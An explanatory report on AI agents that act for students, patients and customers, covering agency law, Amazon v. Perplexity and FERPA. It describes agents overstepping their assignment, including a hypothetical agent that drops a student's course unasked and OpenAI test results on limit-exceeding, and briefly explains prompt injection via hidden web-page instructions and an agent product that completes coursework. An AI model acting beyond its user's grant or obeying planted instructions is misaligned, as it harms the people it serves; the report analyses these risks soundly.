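# Governing AI agents that act for users in education and other sensitive domains

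## Agents that act for a student, patient or customer

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and carry them out through tools, accounts or a browser. Given a goal in ordinary language, it can search a website, fill in a form, send an email, buy something or enrol a student in a course. The user is the person the agent acts for, such as a student, parent, patient or bank customer. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work, such as a university or hospital.

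Agents that act for their users became ordinary consumer products during 2026. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in September, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, became available to subscribers paying $20 a month in early December (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Universities have also begun to run their own agents. All of these agents can access records and influence decisions that the law protects, but legislators wrote most of those protections with human users in mind.

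### How an agent works

The AI model inside an agent produces only text. The software around it turns some of that text into action. It gives the model a list of tools (open a page, click a button, read a calendar, send a message) and a format for calling them. A cycle then runs:

1. The model receives the user's goal, the list of tools and any earlier results.
2. It writes a call to one tool, for example a search for open sections of a statistics course.
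3. The surrounding software runs the call on the website or account.
4. The result comes back as text: a page, a confirmation, an error message.
5. The model reads the result and writes the next call, until the goal seems met or it stops to ask the user something.

Nate Ober, who works on education technology at Amazon Web Services, described the same loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting in Government Technology's *AI Agents in Education*. He added that the margin of error compounds with each step. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of completing twenty steps without an error. Real agents can do better because they read the result of each step and can correct a mistake, but only if the result reveals the mistake and the step can still be reversed.

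A chatbot only gives an answer, while an agent can also act on it. In the email example from an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a chatbot helps to draft the words, while an agent could receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. ChatGPT now offers both. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that its Chat mode only reads the tabs open in a user's Chrome browser, while its Work mode can send messages, fill in forms and download files in them.

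A chatbot does not become an agent by looking things up, according to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) from the DRCF, a group of four UK regulators. Syracuse University's assistant Clementine, for instance, searches the course catalogue. The university's *Clementine Takes On Registration Season* reports that 2,038 students asked it 8,217 questions in its first 37 days, from 25 March to 30 April 2026. One student wanted a 14-credit schedule with no Friday classes. Clementine can suggest classes for such a schedule, but the student still has to register for them. The university next plans to connect Clementine to each student's degree audit, which lists the degree requirements the student has met and those that remain.

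When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, somebody may or may not act on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake. *AI Agents*, a June 2026 advisory from the University of Kansas, lists deleted files, changed grades and incorrect messages among the possible results, often before the user can intervene.

### How an agent gets into an account

Students do much of their coursework through a learning management system (LMS), such as Canvas or Blackboard, where a school keeps courses, assignments and grades. Schools usually handle enrolment and degree audits in a separate student information system. In both systems, what a person can do depends on who has signed in. For example, a student can submit an essay but can't change its grade, as an instructor can.

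Some agents enter such systems with an access token, a string of characters that a service issues once the user has signed in and approved the access. The agent sends the token with each request instead of a password. A token can have an expiry date and limits, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it.

Other agents work inside the user's own signed-in browser, where they can generally do whatever the user can do. Mangalam (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* that Google's Gemini Spark carries out tasks this way, using accounts already logged in to Chrome and passwords saved there.

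Everything an agent reads is also a way in for an attacker. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document. The model receives the user's request and the page alike as text, and it may follow the planted instructions as if the user had written them. The University of Kansas warns that an agent under such control could download files or share passwords without the user's knowledge. Google gives a similar warning about web pages that carry instructions meant to manipulate agents, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

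### Institution-run and user-run agents

An institution-run agent is one that a school or other organisation deploys for the people it serves. In early 2025, the University of Arizona began piloting one with the startup Risely for the coaches who support students on its online degrees. According to the university's *How the U of A is Pioneering Agentic AI*, the agent draws on the learning management system, enrolment data and a database of contacts with students. It flags students with falling grades, poor progress reports or holds on their enrolment, and drafts an email to each. A coach reviews and sends the email, and the software logs the contact. The agent can read grades and enrolments but can write only to the contacts database.

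Arizona reports a 32-fold increase in outreach productivity, which measures the coaches' output. The retention figures for fall 2026 will make it clearer whether more students stay enrolled.

Other institution-run agents vary in how much they can do. Government Technology reported that Canvas now includes a tool that carries out instructors' requests. If an instructor asks for an extension for one student, for example, the tool changes the due date, sets up a reminder for the student and reminds the instructor to grade the late work separately. The instructor's request serves as the approval. *Scaling Advising* (Blackwell and Shirkey, 2026) presents an advising assistant at the University of South Carolina that answers policy questions with citations and leaves high-risk requests to human advisers.

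A user-run agent is one that a person chooses and brings to an organisation's systems. AI browsers are the clearest example. Chrome's auto browse feature fills forms, compares pages and builds grocery orders, and asks the user to approve sensitive actions, as Kanchwala reported. Google first sold it only with its two most expensive AI plans, then extended it in December to a cheaper plan in the US and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Some students already have agents do their coursework inside the LMS, which raises the question of what a user can authorise an agent to do.

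Muse and Dots go further than a browser feature because they keep working after the user has left. Meta says Muse, which is open only to people aged 18 and over, can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can now sign in to websites through a password manager; purchases still need the user's approval, and a new activity view lets the user stop or redirect a task. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices, without being asked, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

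Agents that work for days create problems that a single chat does not. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Introduces Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026) reports that disconnecting an app stops new access, but the agent keeps whatever it has already taken from the app. Users also cannot inspect or edit individual memories. In OpenAI's own testing, the agents exceeded the limits of their assignments more often as the number of intervening tasks grew.

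The two groups differ in who controls the agent, though the technology may be identical. OpenAI is also piloting specialist Dots for organisations, with their own identities and credentials. A university that deploys an agent can negotiate the contract, test the product and decide which databases the agent may alter. It has much less say over a student's own agent. That agent uses the student's login, and its clicks may be indistinguishable from hers in the university's server records.

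### Degrees of autonomy

*AI Agents in Higher Education* (Burley, 2025), a white paper from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, sorts university systems by autonomy, meaning the capacity to operate without moment-to-moment human intervention. Non-autonomous systems work in the background on narrow tasks such as scheduling, purchasing or flagging students at risk of failing. Hybrid systems, such as AI tutors, writing assistants and chatbots, deal directly with students and staff. People set the overall goal for these systems but often leave the steps open. Autonomous agents would act as teaching assistants or research collaborators, or even lead research projects.

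Burley treats these categories as points on a continuum, and some systems fit more than one. The white paper describes Georgia State University's chatbot Pounce, which answers questions on enrolment and financial aid, as both a hybrid system and an early sign of autonomy. In 2025 Burley found no strong example of a truly autonomous system in higher education. In March 2026 the DRCF still described most deployed agents as needing close supervision and handling only tasks with a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. But six months later Meta and OpenAI were selling agents that keep working between conversations.

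A scale of autonomy doesn't measure what a system can change. An autonomous agent with read-only access may do less harm than a simple script that can drop a student's courses. The scale is also a tool for institutions. Burley recommends closer oversight of hybrid and autonomous systems, but a university can oversee only the systems it knows about.

OpenAI's *Hello Education. Meet Agents* focuses on how to divide work between agents and staff, which OpenAI calls "controlled delegation". Agents prepare, route, recommend, draft and escalate within set boundaries, leaving an audit trail, and staff make the decisions. In admissions, for example, an agent would assemble the file and flag missing documents, and the admissions team would judge the applicant. In OpenAI's example of a financial-aid appeal, a chatbot tells the student how to appeal, while an agent retrieves the policy, identifies missing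 materials, prepares a case summary, drafts the next message and routes it to the right office. OpenAI expects institutions to begin with agents that help one member of staff and then share the workflows that work well.

This account comes from a seller and offers no results, though Arizona's pilot follows the same pattern. The line between preparing and deciding is also less clear than it sounds, because a coach with hundreds of students will mostly see the ones the software brings forward and will often send its draft unchanged. Controlled delegation also describes work done for the institution, whereas OpenAI's own Dots, when used by a student, can send the email themselves.

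### What makes a domain sensitive

An agent's mistakes can do more harm in education, health care, finance and public services than in grocery shopping, where a bad order costs the user some money and has to be placed again. Records in these domains are confidential, and an agent that reads the screen may send student or financial records to an outside company. In the US, a federal law, FERPA, governs the student records. Decisions about a university place, a course of treatment, a mortgage or a disability benefit can shape a person's life. Many of the people served are children, are ill, or depend on a parent or carer to act for them, so the person instructing the agent may not be the one who bears the result. Mistakes can also be hard to repair. A missed deadline may set someone back a year, and a medical record can't be made private again once a stranger has read it.

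Ober suggests asking what the consequences would be if an agent were wrong 10 percent of the time. Ober would use an agent if the result were a slightly worse course suggestion, but not if it were a wrong amount of financial aid. Both errors could happen at the same university, which is a reason to consider the particular action as well as the sector.

### A student's timetable

In a hypothetical case, a 19-year-old student near the end of a two-year degree is taking 12 credits. She asks the agent in her browser to arrange a timetable that lets her graduate in May. The agent reads her degree audit and finds a required course she has not taken. That course clashes with a 3-credit course she is taking now, so the agent drops the current one. It then tries to enrol her in the required course, finds it full, and emails her adviser for help.

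When the student next checks, she is enrolled in 9 credits, which puts her May graduation at risk. Her financial aid is also at risk, because US federal aid rules generally require at least 12 credits a term for an undergraduate to count as full-time, and many scholarships require full-time study.

No attacker was involved, no software failed, and her login permitted every click. The harm would not have occurred if the agent had looked for an open seat before dropping anything. A chatbot with the same poor plan would not have changed her enrolment, and neither would an agent with Arizona's restrictions, which can read enrolment data but not alter it. Whether she authorised the drop is debatable, because rearranging a timetable means changing it, but she did not ask to become a part-time student. She can try to re-enrol if no one has taken her seat, but the email to her adviser has already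 been sent.

The same could happen to a patient whose agent cancels one appointment to get an earlier one, or to a bank customer whose agent empties one account to pay from another. Each case raises the questions of what an agent may do without a person's approval, what it owes the user when it acts, and how people can review and undo what it has done.

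## What a user can authorise an agent to do

The student in the timetable case gave her agent a goal and her login, but never said whether it could drop a course. Courts have long had to decide what human agents, such as lawyers, brokers and shop managers, may do without explicit instructions, and those decisions make up agency law. Lawyers call the person who grants the authority the principal, and for an AI agent the principal is the user.

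Delegated authority is the power to act that someone entitled to act grants to an agent. Its scope is the actions, data and time period that the grant covers. An access token can enforce part of that scope, but a token that lets an agent change an enrolment doesn't prove that the student wanted the change.

### Actual and apparent authority

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow, says that a human agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. This authority covers steps that the task needs, even if the principal never listed them. If the student had asked an assistant to fix her timetable, the assistant could reasonably have swapped one section of a course for another. Leaving her with 9 credits would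 be harder to defend, since a sensible assistant would have guessed that she wanted to keep her financial aid, or would have asked her.

Apparent authority depends on what the other side believes, and the agent's word alone is not enough to justify that belief. Suppose a shop has filled a customer's orders through her assistant for years. She tells the assistant to stop buying but doesn't tell the shop. If the assistant places one more order, she has to pay for it, because her own conduct gave the shop good reason to think the assistant still acted for her.

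Both doctrines assume that the agent is a person. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Apparent authority also fits badly because registry staff who see a valid login think they are dealing with the student herself, not her assistant. In the timetable case, they would probably treat the dropped course as her own doing. Her actual instructions to the agent would matter mainly if she petitioned the registrar or complained to the provider.

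### Contracts that nobody reviews

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law on electronic records and signatures. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and a federal law, the E-SIGN Act, covers much of the same ground nationwide. Under UETA, an electronic agent is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without review by an individual. Section 14, which appears in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* as that state enacted it, has three rules:

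- Two electronic agents can form a contract, even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms.
- An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for instance when the individual takes a step that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal.
- Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

If a student's agent orders a textbook through a shop's automated checkout, the sale can bind both the student and the shop even if no person on either side reviewed it. The law's drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they acknowledged in their commentary that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left courts room to adapt.

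Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* removes only the objection that nobody reviewed the contract. If a student's agent places an order, the shop may still have to show that the order was the student's act. Section 9 lets it do so in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure such as a password worked, which favours the shop whenever an agent uses its user's own login. The Act also applies only between parties who have agreed to do business electronically, so it doesn't oblige a university to deal with agents. And much of what a student does in her account, such as answering a quiz question, doesn't form a contract.

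### From the student's permission to the agent's

A simple argument would settle what an agent may do in a student's account:

1. The student may do X in her account.
2. Whatever a person may do, she may do through an agent.
3. So the agent may do X.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about the student needs care, because software often lets people do things that the rules forbid. For example, a quiz page will accept answers from a student who has her notes open in a closed-book test. The premise about delegation is more doubtful. It resembles the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself, but the maxim has exceptions. Under the Restatement, if a person can't delegate an act, an agent's performance of it doesn't count as hers. Six things that students do online help to show which acts can't be delegated.

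A student can easily authorise an agent to pay a fee. The university has little interest in who makes the payment, which is why parents and employers often pay fees. The agent needs the student's permission and a spending limit.

Enrolling in a course is similar, though the choice matters more. The university needs to know that the student wants the course and accepts the cost, and an agent can convey that as well as an adviser can. The university may still have reasons to keep agents out of its registration system. Software that checks for a free seat every few seconds gives its user an advantage over classmates who check by hand. If the university bans agents for this reason, the student can't waive the ban, because it protects other people.

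Assistive technology shows how much help people can have with something they must do themselves. A student who can't use a mouse may control the browser by voice, and a scribe may write down the exam answers a student dictates. The exam is still the student's own work because the student chose the words. US disability law often requires universities to allow this kind of help. An AI agent does the same job as the scribe if it clicks the answer the student has chosen, but not if it also chooses the answer, even though the server may receive the same click in both cases.

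Students apply for US federal financial aid on the FAFSA, a form that ends with a signed certification that the information is true. A deliberately false answer can lead to a fine or prison. Someone else may help prepare the form, so an agent could reasonably find the figures and fill in the boxes. But the signature is the applicant's own statement about what she knows and promises, and an agent that signs before she has read the form attributes to her a statement she never made. The US Department of Education tells applicants not to share the login that serves as their signature, even with their parents.

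Deciding to release records is likewise separate from delivering the consent form. FERPA, the student-records law, generally requires a signed consent that identifies the records, the purpose and the recipient. An agent can deliver the form if the student has decided that a particular scholarship fund may see her transcript. If she has only asked the agent to apply for any scholarship she might win, the agent would be choosing who sees her records, without her consent to any particular disclosure.

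Delegating a quiz to an agent defeats the purpose of the quiz, as it would with a driving test. An instructor sets a quiz to find out what the student knows or to make her practise, and neither happens if an agent supplies the answers, even if she clearly authorised it.

Some acts need only a person's authorisation, but others she must do herself. One test is whether the act would still serve its purpose if someone else did it with her permission. A parent can pay a student's fee, for example, but a friend can't take her quiz, because the score would measure the friend's knowledge. Many tasks contain both sorts of act. An agent can upload a student's finished essay, but it can't write the essay for her or tick the box declaring that the work is her own.

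The test is harder to apply when the purpose is unclear. A weekly reading quiz might measure understanding, encourage students to do the reading or record who is still attending. The instructor decides which purpose the quiz serves, and can allow agents. In a computing course that teaches students to direct agents, the agent's work may be part of the exercise.

### When the user is a child

An agent can't give a child powers that the child lacks. Under the Restatement, a person can act through an agent only if she has the legal capacity to act in person. In most US states, people under 18 can make contracts but can usually cancel them, with exceptions for necessities such as food. If a 16-year-old's agent buys an online course, section 14 may support the sale, but she may still be able to cancel it.

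Some school decisions belong to a parent. A 15-year-old can let an agent list her homework deadlines or draft a message to a teacher, since she could do both alone. She can't authorise it to sign a permission slip that the school reserves for a parent, and an agent that signed through the parent's account would be making a false statement in the parent's name. Parents' authority also has limits. A mother may approve her son's use of an agent, but she can't authorise it to take his quiz, because she can't take it for him herself. Providers also set their own age limits. Meta's Muse, for example, requires users to be 18, which excludes most high-school students.

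### Amazon v. Perplexity

The simple argument also leaves out the website's owner. The leading US case on whether a user's permission is enough when the owner objects is about shopping. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can browse and buy inside a user's Amazon account.

In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had previously managed Amazon accounts, an arrangement Amazon said could make it difficult for customers to return products. Perplexity had then agreed to keep its agents out of the Amazon store until the two companies reached terms. Amazon first identified Comet's agent in the store in early August 2025.

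Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*). Perplexity declined to use an identifying label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Perplexity responded that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

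To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California found that Amazon was likely to succeed. Customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had not authorised its access. Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. It barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete the customer data the agents had collected there. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

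Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that brought users' social-media accounts together, and with their permission it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. It continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. The court held that the users' permission could not override Facebook's refusal. It compared the company to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun, since the bank can refuse him entry despite the friend's consent. On this reasoning, an agent in a password-protected account needs permission from both the user and the site.

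#### The ruling of 4 August 2026

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion concentrated on a question that the court in *Power Ventures* had largely passed over, namely who "accesses" the website. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the court understood the system:

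1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions for the next step, which the Assistant carries out in the user's browser.

The panel concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The Assistant could not have accessed them under the CFAA either, because the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). That left the user as the one who had accessed them. The California claim failed for the same reason, even though the state defines access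 more broadly.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed the Assistant inside password-protected pages. Rijo (2026) reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The panel did not choose between these comparisons. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. It saw a closer parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a district court had declined to treat a browser extension as accessing Meta's servers when it passively collected data already on users' computers.

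The judges also considered how a win for Amazon would affect customers. The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a civil one, so if the Assistant's visits were unlawful access by Perplexity, the shoppers who used it might be guilty of helping. Courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Amazon offered little evidence of harm, mostly claims that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price, and the panel found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

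On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the court left the panel's ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

#### What the ruling leaves open

The panel wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It interpreted one word in two hacking statutes, on the evidence available at an early stage of the case. The result could differ for an agent that acts with more autonomy, or for one whose provider contacts the website from its own servers. A shopper might not notice whether a browser agent runs on her laptop or in a data centre, but the provider's legal position could be quite different. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, expects courts to examine closely what each provider does for its users,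 with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

Website owners can still rely on contract law. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit ruled in favour of hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, on the hacking claim, but LinkedIn then won on breach of contract. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

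Amazon has since relied on its terms against Meta too. In September, people who used Muse to shop on Amazon began seeing a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use that customers had accepted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords, which go into secure storage.

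On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its servers did. The August ruling depends heavily on what those servers do, so new evidence about them could matter a good deal.

### What the ruling means for an LMS

A company that runs a learning management system is in much the same position as Amazon. If a student's agent works through the browser on her own laptop, the company would probably lose a hacking claim against the agent's provider in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Courts elsewhere in the US could rule differently. If the provider's own servers log in to the system, the claim is stronger, and *Power Ventures* is the closer precedent.

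A university can forbid agents in an exam whether or not a court would call their use hacking, because it already has conduct rules, a disciplinary process and a continuing relationship with the student. A shop such as Amazon can enforce its terms against customers only by closing their accounts or suing them, and either way it loses business.

The ruling also shifts attention to the student, because if the user is the person who accesses the site, the student opened the exam, read the classmates' posts and sent the message. Goldman asks whether websites could now bring hacking claims against users. This seems unlikely if the agent stays on pages the student may visit. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using permitted information for an improper purpose doesn't exceed authorised access, but taking information from off-limits parts of a system does. The case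 is harder if an agent looking for lecture notes gets into a restricted folder and copies next week's exam. The CFAA requires intentional access, and the student could truthfully say she never intended it, but the university would still have to rewrite the exam.

When a university runs an agent, as the University of Arizona does, the agent rarely lacks permission to use the university's website, but it may lack the student's agreement. For example, an adviser's agent may have the university's permission to enrol students through its system, but the student may not have chosen the course.

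### Agents and coursework

Once a student signs in to Canvas in an AI browser, the browser can open an assignment, answer the questions and submit the result. In early 2026 a start-up built a product called Einstein to do this. The start-up advertised that Einstein had its own computer, which it used to log in to Canvas, watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and hand in homework automatically. If that was accurate, the August ruling would do little to protect the start-up, because the start-up's machines rather than the student's would have contacted Canvas.

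A student who uses such a tool has authorised everything it does, and her login is valid. But employers, graduate schools and, if she is studying nursing, future patients rely on her grade as evidence of what she can do, and none of them agreed to let the tool do her work. Her classmates also lose if the instructor grades on a curve or concludes from the high scores that the class is ready for harder material.

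In October 2025 the Modern Language Association, the main US body for scholars of language and literature, published a statement on agents in educational technology. It called on companies to give educators control over how agents operate in their courses. Vendors of learning management systems have answered that they can't reliably detect agents, which act under a student's login when they run in her browser.

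Existing university rules cover much of what a student might authorise an agent to do. Academic-integrity codes generally forbid students to hand in work that isn't their own, and computing policies commonly forbid them to share passwords, which a student would have to do to use a service that logs in for her. But a browser agent may never need the password, and if a code refers to help from "another person", a student could argue that software isn't one. The Ninth Circuit's holding that the user acts and the agent is only a tool wouldn't help her, because it concerned who entered a computer system, and integrity codes concern who did the thinking.

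A ban on "AI agents" would be too broad, since it would cover reminders and some assistive software, and students would struggle to say which of their programs count. Rules that name specific acts are easier to follow. For example, an agent may read deadlines, organise files and upload finished work, but may not answer questions, write discussion posts or mark a lecture as watched unless the instructor allows it. Such rules help honest students see where the limit is but do little to stop dishonest ones. To deal with dishonest use, universities and companies have three main options: blocking agents, having providers refuse the work, and changing the assessment.

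#### Blocking agents

Blocking agents is appealing largely because it would leave courses unchanged. It works best against agents that identify themselves, but a provider whose agent does so risks losing access while its rivals keep theirs. Amazon tried technical blocks against Comet before it sued, but they failed, according to Wilson Sonsini, and a university has less money to spend on blocking agents than Amazon does.

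Mistaking a person for a bot is also more serious in a university than on Amazon, because a student wrongly flagged by a learning management system may face a misconduct hearing, while a shopper just can't make a purchase. Students who use voice control or other assistive software are particularly at risk, because their clicks and keystrokes may look automated. A log that resembles an agent's activity is therefore weak grounds for a penalty. Blocking agents makes more sense for a supervised exam on a university's own computers, where staff control the software and can arrange accommodations in advance.

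#### Refusal by providers

Providers can recognise coursework better than the LMS can. Their models read the page, including the heading "Quiz 3" and the points for each question, and could then stop or offer to explain the material instead. Public pressure can also change what providers do. In September 2025 Google added a "homework help" button to Chrome that appeared on course pages, and paused it after educators objected.

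It is hard for an agent to refuse only prohibited schoolwork, because a page seldom shows what the instructor permits. A practice quiz can look exactly like a graded one, and some courses encourage students to use AI. A model that refused everything resembling schoolwork would be useless to a student who wanted to test herself, or to a teacher checking an answer key. Learning management system companies could help by adding a standard label to each assignment that states whether agents may complete it. Cooperative providers could then follow the instructor's choice without guessing, which would partly meet the Modern Language Association's request. A company whose whole product is finished homework would ignore the label, and a student who runs a freely available model on her own computer could ignore it too. Refusal would still stop a good deal of casual cheating, since many students will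 use whichever agent comes with their browser.

#### Redesigned assessment

Instructors can also stop relying on unsupervised work as evidence of what a student knows. They can hold exams in person, ask students to explain their essays aloud, or grade a project through drafts and meetings. None of these methods requires detecting an agent. An essay that a student can't discuss is a problem whether software, a friend or a paid ghostwriter wrote it.

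Oral and in-person exams have considerable drawbacks. Ten minutes of conversation with each of 300 students takes 50 hours, before any grading. Many online students work, care for children or live far from a campus, and compulsory in-person exams would shut some of them out. Timed exams measure different things from a research paper, and a student with an anxiety disorder or a stammer may do badly in an oral exam on a subject she knows well. Requiring drafts offers less protection than it once did, because an agent can write those too.

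Even so, redesign is the strongest option for work that certifies competence, because it still works when blocking and refusal fail. A programme could supervise only a few assessments, covering the skills that a degree certifies, and leave weekly quizzes and discussion posts as practice that carries little credit. A student could still send an agent to do the practice, but she would gain few marks and arrive at the supervised assessments unprepared.

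## FERPA and the school rules that add to it

When an agent reads a student's degree audit, the main US law that applies is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). Congress passed it in 1974, when schools were giving pupils' files to outsiders while often refusing to show them to parents. Its sponsor, Senator James Buckley, warned that false and damaging material could build up in files that families never saw. The Act lets families see the records and gives them some control over who else can see them.

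FERPA applies to schools that receive money from US Department of Education programmes. These include federal student grants and loans, so the Act covers almost every university as well as the public schools. The statute, 20 U.S.C. 1232g, leaves much of the detail to regulations, 34 CFR Part 99, and neither mentions AI. The U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* contains the full text of the regulations.

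### Who holds the rights

An education record is information, recorded in any medium, that relates directly to a student and is maintained by a school or a party acting for it. Degree audits, transcripts, course schedules and disciplinary files all qualify. A teacher's private notes don't count if the teacher uses them only as a memory aid and shares them with nobody but a temporary substitute.

Parents hold the rights under FERPA until the student turns 18 or enters postsecondary education. The 19-year-old in the timetable case therefore holds her own rights. Her mother can't demand the audit, but the university may choose to share it with her mother if the student is her mother's dependant for tax purposes. The parents of a 15-year-old in high school hold the rights, but the school may still show the student her own records.

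### Consent and the school-official exception

A school generally needs signed and dated written consent before it discloses personally identifiable information from a student's record. Letting someone view the information on a screen counts as disclosure. An electronic signature is valid if it authenticates a particular person as the source of the consent and indicates that person's approval. An agent that clicks "I consent" using a student's saved password might meet the authentication requirement, but if the student never saw the form, the click is poor evidence that she approved it.

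There are many exceptions to the consent rule, and schools rely most on the one for school officials. A member of staff qualifies if the school has determined that he or she has a legitimate educational interest in the record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), the Department of Education takes this to mean that the person needs the record to do the job. An outside company can also count as a school official, on four conditions:

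1. The school has determined that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the records.
2. The company does work that the school would otherwise give to its own employees.
3. The school directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records.
4. The company uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and doesn't pass them on without consent unless it does so for the school under another exception.

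The school must also publish a yearly notice with its criteria for who counts as a school official and what counts as a legitimate interest, and take reasonable steps to ensure that each official sees only the records he or she needs.

The Department accepts a contract and, in some cases, a product's terms of service as evidence of "direct control." So a university could meet the condition without any technical means of stopping a vendor's agent in the middle of a task.

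FERPA also requires schools to keep, with each student's records, a log of the parties that requested or received information and their reasons. The student may inspect this log, but the school doesn't have to include disclosures to school officials or disclosures the student consented to. Since most software vendors count as school officials, a student could find the log empty even though several companies hold copies of her record.

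### Seeing and correcting a record

Under FERPA, a school must let a student see her records within a reasonable time of her request, and at most 45 days. It must also answer reasonable requests to explain what the records mean. Testifying for the American Civil Liberties Union before a House subcommittee, Cody Venzke pointed out that schools have no duty under FERPA to tell families what a record contains unless the family asks to see it (*Statement of Cody Venzke*, 2025). Even families who do ask can struggle if a technology company holds the data, and Venzke described parents getting the runaround.

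If she thinks a record is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of her privacy, she can ask the school to amend it. If the school refuses, she can have a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome, present evidence and bring a lawyer at her own expense. The decision must be in writing and give reasons. If she loses, she can add a statement of disagreement, which the school must keep with the contested part of the record and disclose whenever it discloses that part.

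This procedure doesn't let a student appeal a grade. Buckley and another senator, Claiborne Pell, explained in 1974 that the hearing was meant to check whether the school had recorded the grade the teacher actually gave. A student can use it if the teacher awarded a B and the system shows a D, but not if she thinks her essay deserved an A. The distinction is less clear when software does the grading. If a program gave no marks for a correct answer because it couldn't read the handwriting, she could reasonably call the score inaccurate, but the school could reply that it had accurately recorded the score the program produced.

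The hearing would not help much in the timetable case either, because the record correctly shows that the student dropped a 3-credit course and is now taking 9 credits. She might have a better argument if the university's system had also recorded "student requested drop", because that could be misleading.

### Enforcement without lawsuits

The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that a student can't sue a school under FERPA. The student in that case was training to be a teacher, and he sued after the university told the state agency that certifies teachers about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him. A jury awarded him about $1.16 million, including $450,000 for the FERPA violation. Washington's highest court had upheld the FERPA award, partly because the Act was meant to benefit students, according to a brief the U.S. Department of Justice filed in the case.

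The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that Congress had not clearly given individual students a right they could enforce. FERPA tells the government not to fund schools that have a policy or practice of improper disclosure. The ruling did not affect state-law claims such as defamation, which accounted for part of Doe's award.

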